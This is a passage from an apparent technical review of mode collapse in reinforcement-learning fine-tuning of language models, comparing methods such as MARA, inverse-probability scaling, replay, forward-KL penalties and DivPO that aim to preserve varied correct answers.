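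The Olmo developers applied DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone to the same fine-tuned Think model. They compared only the accuracy of the two resulting models, which had similar average scores on a set of benchmarks (72.7 and 71.9). Measuring the variety of the models' correct answers would remove the effect of the order of training, but the prompts and algorithms would still differ between the two signals.

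Finally, the embeddings exclude a Think model's reasoning but include any reasoning shown in an Instruct model's answer. A gap between the routes could therefore come partly from where each model writes its reasoning.

### Does moral reasoning need varied answers?

Moral questions often have several defensible answers, so training that preserves variety might do better on them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* by keeping the reward the same and changing the training algorithm. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed scoring criteria written by experts. One part covers everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

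A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, such as considering the people affected. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that the answer meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. Using GPT-5 as the judge during training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its judgments. The Qwen model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69% on ethical theories.

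Four of the five algorithms compared are designed to maximise reward. The fifth, FlowRL, is meant to produce each answer with a probability proportional to exp(c × reward), where c is a constant, so that answers with similar scores all remain likely. The table gives the average score of a single answer.

| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Llama, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
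| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO scored highest throughout, so a model didn't need diversity-seeking training to score well. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column. The reward-maximising methods differ so much from one another that DAPO's lead may come from its other features rather than from ignoring diversity.

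FlowRL's objective also makes a somewhat lower average score likely. Writing out the KL divergence between the policy and FlowRL's target shows that minimising it is the same as maximising

average reward + (entropy of the policy) / c

FlowRL therefore gives up some reward for variety. Suppose two defensible answers score 0.70 and 0.60, and c is 10. FlowRL's ideal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%, for an average score of 0.67. A policy that always gives the first answer scores 0.70. Whether including the second answer is worth the lost 0.03 depends on what users want, which the average score doesn't show.

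Zhang and colleagues also averaged the scores of eight answers, but this measure doesn't reward variety either, because eight copies of one good answer score as high as eight different good answers.

To explain the results, the researchers compared 500 high-scoring answers to each of several moral and mathematical questions. They embedded the answers and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. In the six cases they show, the moral answers formed tighter clusters, while the mathematical answers spread across several groups. They infer that good moral answers vary less than good solutions to maths problems.

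The plots suggest a difference, but t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, and six examples are too few to show that it is general. The clustering may also come from the scoring. If a judge rewards an answer for covering a list of considerations, answers that follow the list will score well and resemble each other. A short answer that defends one position might be just as reasonable but score lower.

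One example in the study asks whether a fashion blogger should praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Two answers each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ all analysed the situation, listed pros and cons, and recommended honest criticism along with a private message to the brand. Even FlowRL's two answers were nearly the same in this example. The study did not measure how varied each trained model's answers were, so it can't rule out an advantage for a model whose answers do vary. It also doesn't show whether people facing such a dilemma would benefit from seeing more than one position.

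### Changing only the reward

The closest match to the comparison we need is in *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same 5,000 maths problems, in the same order, using PPO with identical settings and no KL penalty. The reward came from a right-or-wrong checker in one run and, in the other, from a reward model trained on preference data, which scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

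They repeated the comparison with questions from the web, mostly about science and technology. This time, a small language model checked each final answer against a reference. The table shows the percentage of 90 AIME problems each model solved with different numbers of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| Maths problems, checker | 14.3 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
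| Maths problems, reward model | 12.5 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Web questions, checker | 12.1 | 29.4 | 42.2 |
| Web questions, reward model | 11.4 | 25.5 | 35.6 |

After training on maths problems, the two models each solved 35 of the 90 problems when given 32 attempts at each. After training on web questions, the model trained with the checker solved 38 and the one trained with the reward model solved 32. That gap could reflect a real difference in coverage, but six problems is weak evidence when each model was trained only once. When Yin and colleagues ran a different setup twice, its average accuracy on AIME differed by 1.5 points between runs.

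All four trained models still beat the base model at 32 attempts. This doesn't rule out a loss of coverage, because Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

Without a penalty, only the reward model's objective requires a single answer, so the policy trained on it should have become less varied with enough training. But the runs lasted only 60 rounds of sampling and updating, and Yin and colleagues did not measure how the models divided their probability between different correct solutions, which pass@k can't show.

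Their other runs show that ordinary comparisons between RLVR and RLHF are hard to interpret because both the reward and the prompts differ. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the model trained on maths with a checker won 30% of comparisons. Switching to the reward model raised this to 34%, and also switching from maths problems to chat prompts raised it to 61%. Most of the difference in quality between typical RLVR and typical RLHF therefore came from the prompts, and the same could be true of variety.

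*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measures variety on open-ended tasks, though only in wording. It compares a reward that uses rules derived from good reference answers with a reward model. The measure is Self-BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences across five answers per prompt and is higher when the answers are more repetitive. It was 24.0 with the rules, 23.9 with the reward model, and 23.7 for the instruction-tuned model without this training. Neither reward made much difference to variety in wording, but the answers could still differ in how much their meaning varies, as Karouzos and colleagues' results for stories show.

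The missing experiment would train copies of one base model on prompts with several identifiable correct answers, keeping the algorithm, β and the amount of sampling the same. One copy would learn from a checker, one from a reward model fitted to the checker's verdicts, and one from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A difference between the first two would suggest an effect of scoring correct answers unequally, and a further difference in the third would suggest an effect of human preferences. Researchers would need to repeat each run and compare the variety of correct answers when the models are equally accurate, since a model could again look more varied simply because it had learned less.

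## Which changes to training keep several good answers, and what do they reveal about the cause?

If a feature of training causes narrowing, a model trained without it should keep more of its good answers. Researchers have tested most of the proposed causes by changing the reward, the weighting of updates, the penalty or the preference data. Nearly every change increased variety on the tasks its designers chose, but the changes differ in how much they reduce accuracy and in what kind of variety they preserve.

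### Higher rewards for rare correct answers

With tied rewards, the standard objective keeps correct answers in the base model's proportions, so a rare answer stays rare even if training works perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA takes the good answer that the reference model makes most likely as an anchor, and gives every good answer y the reward

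anchor's reward + β × log(π₀(anchor)/π₀(y))

Answers below a quality threshold keep their ordinary reward. The new term cancels π₀(y) in the formula for the optimum, so all good answers end up equally likely. In the five-answer example at β = 0.1, the second answer is the anchor and gets a reward of 1, while the third gets 1.02 and the first gets 1.08. These bonuses change the optimal shares of the three correct answers from 20%, 44% and 36% to a third each.

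GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to reply with either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Under ordinary rewards, with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The ideal optimum keeps that preference, so chance and drift must have played a part in any run that settled on 2. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and were right about as often as the ordinary runs.

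This success doesn't show whether the inherited imbalance or the drift caused the collapse, because MARA acts on both. The KL penalty for each answer is β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Subtracting it from MARA's reward cancels π₀(y) again and leaves a constant minus β × log π(y). A good answer therefore gets more reward the less likely the current policy is to produce it, which counteracts the drift.

The bonus could become too large for long answers. If one correct proof has a log-probability 50 lower than another's, its bonus at β = 0.1 is 5, or five times the reward for being correct. The policy could then get more reward by wording correct proofs strangely than by finding new methods.

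### Removing the advantage of being common

Ordinary training reinforces a common correct answer more than a rare one just because it appears more often. Sinha and colleagues target the drift with inverse-probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, A, four times, another correct answer, B, once, and three wrong answers. Each A now gets a reward of 1 ÷ (4/8) = 2, and B gets 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8. The average reward across the group is 2, so A's advantage is zero and the update reinforces only B. The table compares one update under three rules, with a learning rate of 1. A starts four times as likely as B, and MARA uses β = 0.1.

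| | Advantage of each A | Advantage of B | Advantage of each wrong answer | A's probability relative to B's afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 5.3 |
| GRPO with MARA | +0.72 | +0.99 | −1.29 | 5.1 |
| GRPO with inverse-probability scaling | 0 | +2.45 | −0.82 | 2.9 |

MARA slows the drift slightly in this first update, while inverse-probability scaling reverses it. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average scaled reward equals the number of different correct answers in the group, so a correct answer gains only if its share of the group is below an equal split among those answers. Scaling also lets training continue when every answer is right. If a group contains seven As and one B, both correct, GRPO makes no update, but scaling makes B more likely. A group of eight As produces no change with either method, so scaling can't bring back an answer that has stopped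 appearing.

Sinha and colleagues prove that under exact updates, probabilities settle in proportion to reward. Answers with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 would get 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas the standard objective at β = 0.01 gives the first answer 99.99%. The drawback of proportional probabilities when scores are graded is that a poor answer scoring 0.1 keeps a tenth as much probability as a perfect one, and there may be hundreds of poor answers.

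They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a finite list of acceptable hypotheses. The table shows the share of those hypotheses that appeared in each trained model's samples.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

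FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, so a varied target isn't enough if the updates don't reach it.

These shares can also rise because a model is right more often, so they don't measure variety alone. They depend on the settings too. To avoid enormous rewards, the method treats any share below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 20%, the model recovered 43.9% of the causal graphs when trained with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues describe a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates, but that doesn't explain why groups of 32 did so much worse than the other two sizes.

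### Practising every discovered answer equally

If correct answers are stored, the model can still train on them after the policy stops producing them. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each mode the first time it appears and regularly train the model to reproduce the stored examples, with equal weight on each mode. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to the MaxRL objective and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO. The method needs no extra sampling, only an additional update on at most 16 stored answers per problem.

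On ModeBench's easiest level, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the average pass@8 of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by about 34 percentage points across the five domains. Re:Max's effective number of modes was 1.9 times that of Dr. GRPO. These gains were on new problems, so they didn't come just from repeating stored answers. On the three easier levels, replay raised both accuracy and the chance that two correct answers differ. Accuracy may have improved partly because more groups contained both right and wrong answers, which training with these objectives requires.

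To isolate the effect of equal weighting, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a second version that replayed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it, and kept everything else the same, including the stored answers. Equal weighting kept more variety, most clearly in graph colouring, Countdown and PantryPlan. In graph colouring it gave about 0.6 more modes per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points, though average accuracy across the domains was no different. So replaying past successes helps preserve variety, and replaying rare ones as often as common ones helps further.

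A stronger KL penalty also preserved variety, but on average, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety made the model less accurate. The penalty worked better in Python and PantryPlan because the base model already gave many different correct answers there. A penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model already has, while replay can preserve only the modes that training has found.

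Replay is also far from a full solution. With Dr. GRPO on second-level graph colouring, it raised the effective number of modes only from 1.04 to 1.55, so one colouring still dominated.

### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference distribution's answers. Suppose a policy should match the filtered model in the five-answer example, but the first answer has dropped from 20% to 0.1%. If it drops further to 0.0001%, reverse KL rises only from 0.217 to 0.223, while forward KL rises from 0.88 to 2.26. Reverse KL therefore barely penalizes a policy for losing an answer that has already become rare. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in trained language models, where raising β reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much more slowly.

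Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL to keep training a model on what it could already do. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the base model attempt each training problem eight times. On problems the base model nearly always solves, the policy gets no reward and instead learns to match the base model's correct answers. On the rest, it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty. A second version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that stays finite.

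They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, which matches the training data, and on Spider, which covers other databases. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last row shows a Jensen–Shannon run that applied both rewards and rehearsal to every training problem.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, greedy | Spider, 16 attempts |
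|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, all problems in both parts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Forward and reverse KL preserved coverage equally well on Bird, but forward KL preserved more on other material. The difference was five points on Spider with 16 attempts, and larger when the same models attempted maths problems. Average coverage on the maths problems was 60.4% before training, 48.5% after training with reverse KL and 61.0% after DPH-RL with forward KL. This fits the earlier evidence that updates on one problem damage answers to others, and it suggests that rehearsing old answers limits the damage.

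The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction, because DPH-RL also withholds rewards on easy problems and rehearses only correct answers. Splitting the problems this way matters, since rehearsing every problem (last row) preserved the most coverage but made greedy answers on Bird less accurate than GRPO's. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, ordinary rewards gave less variety than MARA with a forward penalty too. This is compatible with DPH-RL's result because, on the problems DPH-RL only rehearses, there is no reward to offset the penalty, so the ideal policy is the filtered model.

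Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make the filtered model the explicit target on every problem. In their method, α-DPG, each sampled answer earns

(filtered model's probability / policy's probability)^(1 − α) − 1

with an upper limit on large values. Setting α to 0 gives forward KL, and values close to 1 approach reverse KL. Suppose the policy gives the first answer 2% of the time instead of the target 20%, and the second 80% of the time instead of 44%.

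| α | Reward for the first answer | Reward for the second answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +2.16 | −0.26 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.26 | −0.06 | −1 |

As α approaches 1, the rewards for correct answers all approach 0. The rule then becomes an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, shifted down by one point, and no longer favours the neglected answer.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof step. Low values of α gave higher coverage with 256 attempts than any other method they compared, and high values gave the best single-attempt accuracy. They and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered model minimises both forward and reverse KL exactly, and a policy that matched it would face no trade-off between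 accuracy and variety. When a policy falls short of the filtered model, the direction of the divergence determines which errors remain. The trade-off in Lean therefore suggests that the trained policies did fall short, either because the network couldn't represent the filtered model or because training didn't find it.

In its survey of such methods, *SAGE* (2026) notes that changing or weakening the penalty can improve pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

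### Changing the optimiser or the preference data

Preference training has the further problem that small differences in score become large differences in probability. Slocum and colleagues address it by splitting the KL penalty in two. One part rewards the policy for high entropy, and the other penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely. The standard objective gives both parts the weight β. Their method, soft preference learning, gives entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α above), so the ideal probability of an answer is proportional to

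(reference probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α)

In the earlier example, 40% of raters prefer an answer that the reference model gives 99% of the time. A model trained with the standard objective gives that answer 98.5% of the time at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. With separate weights of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the share is 51%, closer to the raters' 40%. A single weight can't achieve this, because lowering it weakens the reference model's influence but also exaggerates the majority's preference.

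Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models on preference pairs with DPO and with their own method. On the hardest GSM8K questions, with 128 attempts per question, their model solved 10% more than the DPO model and 4% more than the DPO model sampled at a higher temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium questions, plain DPO did better. Both methods used the same preference data and reference model, so the entropy weight controls part of the narrowing. But Slocum and colleagues don't recommend reproducing the raters' split exactly. They got the best results with an α between the standard value and 1, perhaps because some disagreement between raters is error.

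*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how the training pairs are chosen but keeps the usual DPO loss, with β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO data often pairs the highest-scoring answer in a batch with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, first sorts the batch into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. It then takes the rarest answer in the high-scoring group as the winner and the most common answer in the low-scoring group as the loser.

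Suppose a model writes ten stories, and three of them score between 8.9 and 9.1. Two of those are about a lighthouse and one is about a beekeeper. Ordinary selection would pick whichever scored 9.1 as the preferred story, but DivPO picks the beekeeper story because its topic is rarer. If four of the low-scoring stories are about a wizard and one is about a dentist, DivPO picks a wizard story as the rejected one because that topic is more common. The model still learns to prefer better stories, but a tiny difference in score no longer determines which good story it is trained to prefer.

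In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated characters with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The DPO baseline was trained on pairs of answers, one that a program had marked as correctly formatted and one that it had marked as incorrectly formatted, so the training data contained no preferences between two valid characters. The table shows unique entries as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

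| Training | Fixed set of pairs | New pairs from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, using word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |

In the DPO row, variety fell by more than half when the model learned from its own fresh outputs instead of a fixed set. A checker made every judgement, so human taste can't explain the drop. The cause could be that training reinforces the answers the model already gives often. With DivPO, variety rose instead, because each new set of pairs favoured whatever had become rare. All valid characters had the same score here, so DivPO didn't need poor answers as losers, and most of its pairs ranked a rare valid character above a common one.

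In one task, models listed five words for a story, and a learned reward model scored the lists. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. When Llama without either kind of training expanded the lists into full stories, DivPO's advantage in unique words was only 15%, and the stories from its lists scored slightly lower than those from Llama's own lists.

### Erased or only unlikely?

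A model may repeat one answer because training destroyed its ability to give others, or because the others have become improbable under that prompt. In the study that proposed typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt. Their technique, verbalized sampling, replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models gained more.

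Since the parameters didn't change, the model must already have been able to produce the additional jokes. Some of the gain is automatic, because a model writing its fourth joke can see the first three and avoid repeating them. The stated probabilities may carry extra information. When asked directly for a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities it wrote down for all the states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large training corpus. These written probabilities show what the model can report about the alternatives, but they don't measure how often it would choose each one.

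In the less hopeful ModeBench results, GPT-5.6 Sol produced under 2% of the known Python solutions in 512 attempts per problem. That many attempts can't show whether the missing solutions are lost or just rare, because an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing. Asking the same model for a list of different solutions would be a better test, though it might not always work. Zhou and Li found that asking their small Countdown model for a different method barely helped, but the model could finish such solutions once they supplied the opening, so alternatives can survive training even when they are hard to get by asking.

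### Which causes do these results support?

Supervised fine-tuning offers a useful comparison, because it can move a distribution in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, reports that it can correct models that are less varied than a target distribution and models that are more varied. The reason is visible in the exact update. If each answer has its own logit, fine-tuning changes that logit in proportion to

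answer's share of the examples − policy's probability for it

Training raises the probability of answers that are too rare and lowers the probability of those that are too common. An answer whose probability is close to zero still gets almost its full push upward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies the push by the answer's probability, which leaves almost none. The trained model's answers are only as varied as the examples.

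The exact update for inverse-probability scaling has the same form, but with shares proportional to reward instead of shares of the examples. Replay uses equal shares for all stored modes, and forward KL uses the base model's shares. These methods came from different theories of collapse, but they all increased variety or coverage, and they all stop an answer from getting more reinforcement just because the model already gives it often. That is good evidence that this feedback is a major cause of narrowing when rewards are tied. Replay's success also supports the idea that training can't restore answers the model no longer samples.

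The evidence on preference data is less specific. Soft preference learning shows that the strength of the objective matters, as does the choice of pairs, according to DivPO. Choosing rare responses as winners, as DivPO does, would counteract a preference for familiar text, but it would also counteract the feedback from the model's own samples, so DivPO's success isn't evidence that human raters caused the narrowing.

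Success also depends on what counts as a different answer. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded end points. With inverse-probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both end points but still settled on a few of the paths to each. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested other reinforcement learning methods for diversity and found that they worked only in individual domains. One of them, GAPO, produced 2.9 times as many effective modes as its control in PantryPlan but had no comparable effect across the benchmark.

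GX-Chen and colleagues' larger experiments had similarly mixed results. When they trained a chat model with a learned reward, MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6, but the embedding measure of diversity barely changed and stayed below the untrained model's. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the number of structurally dissimilar groups among them fell from 67 to 59.
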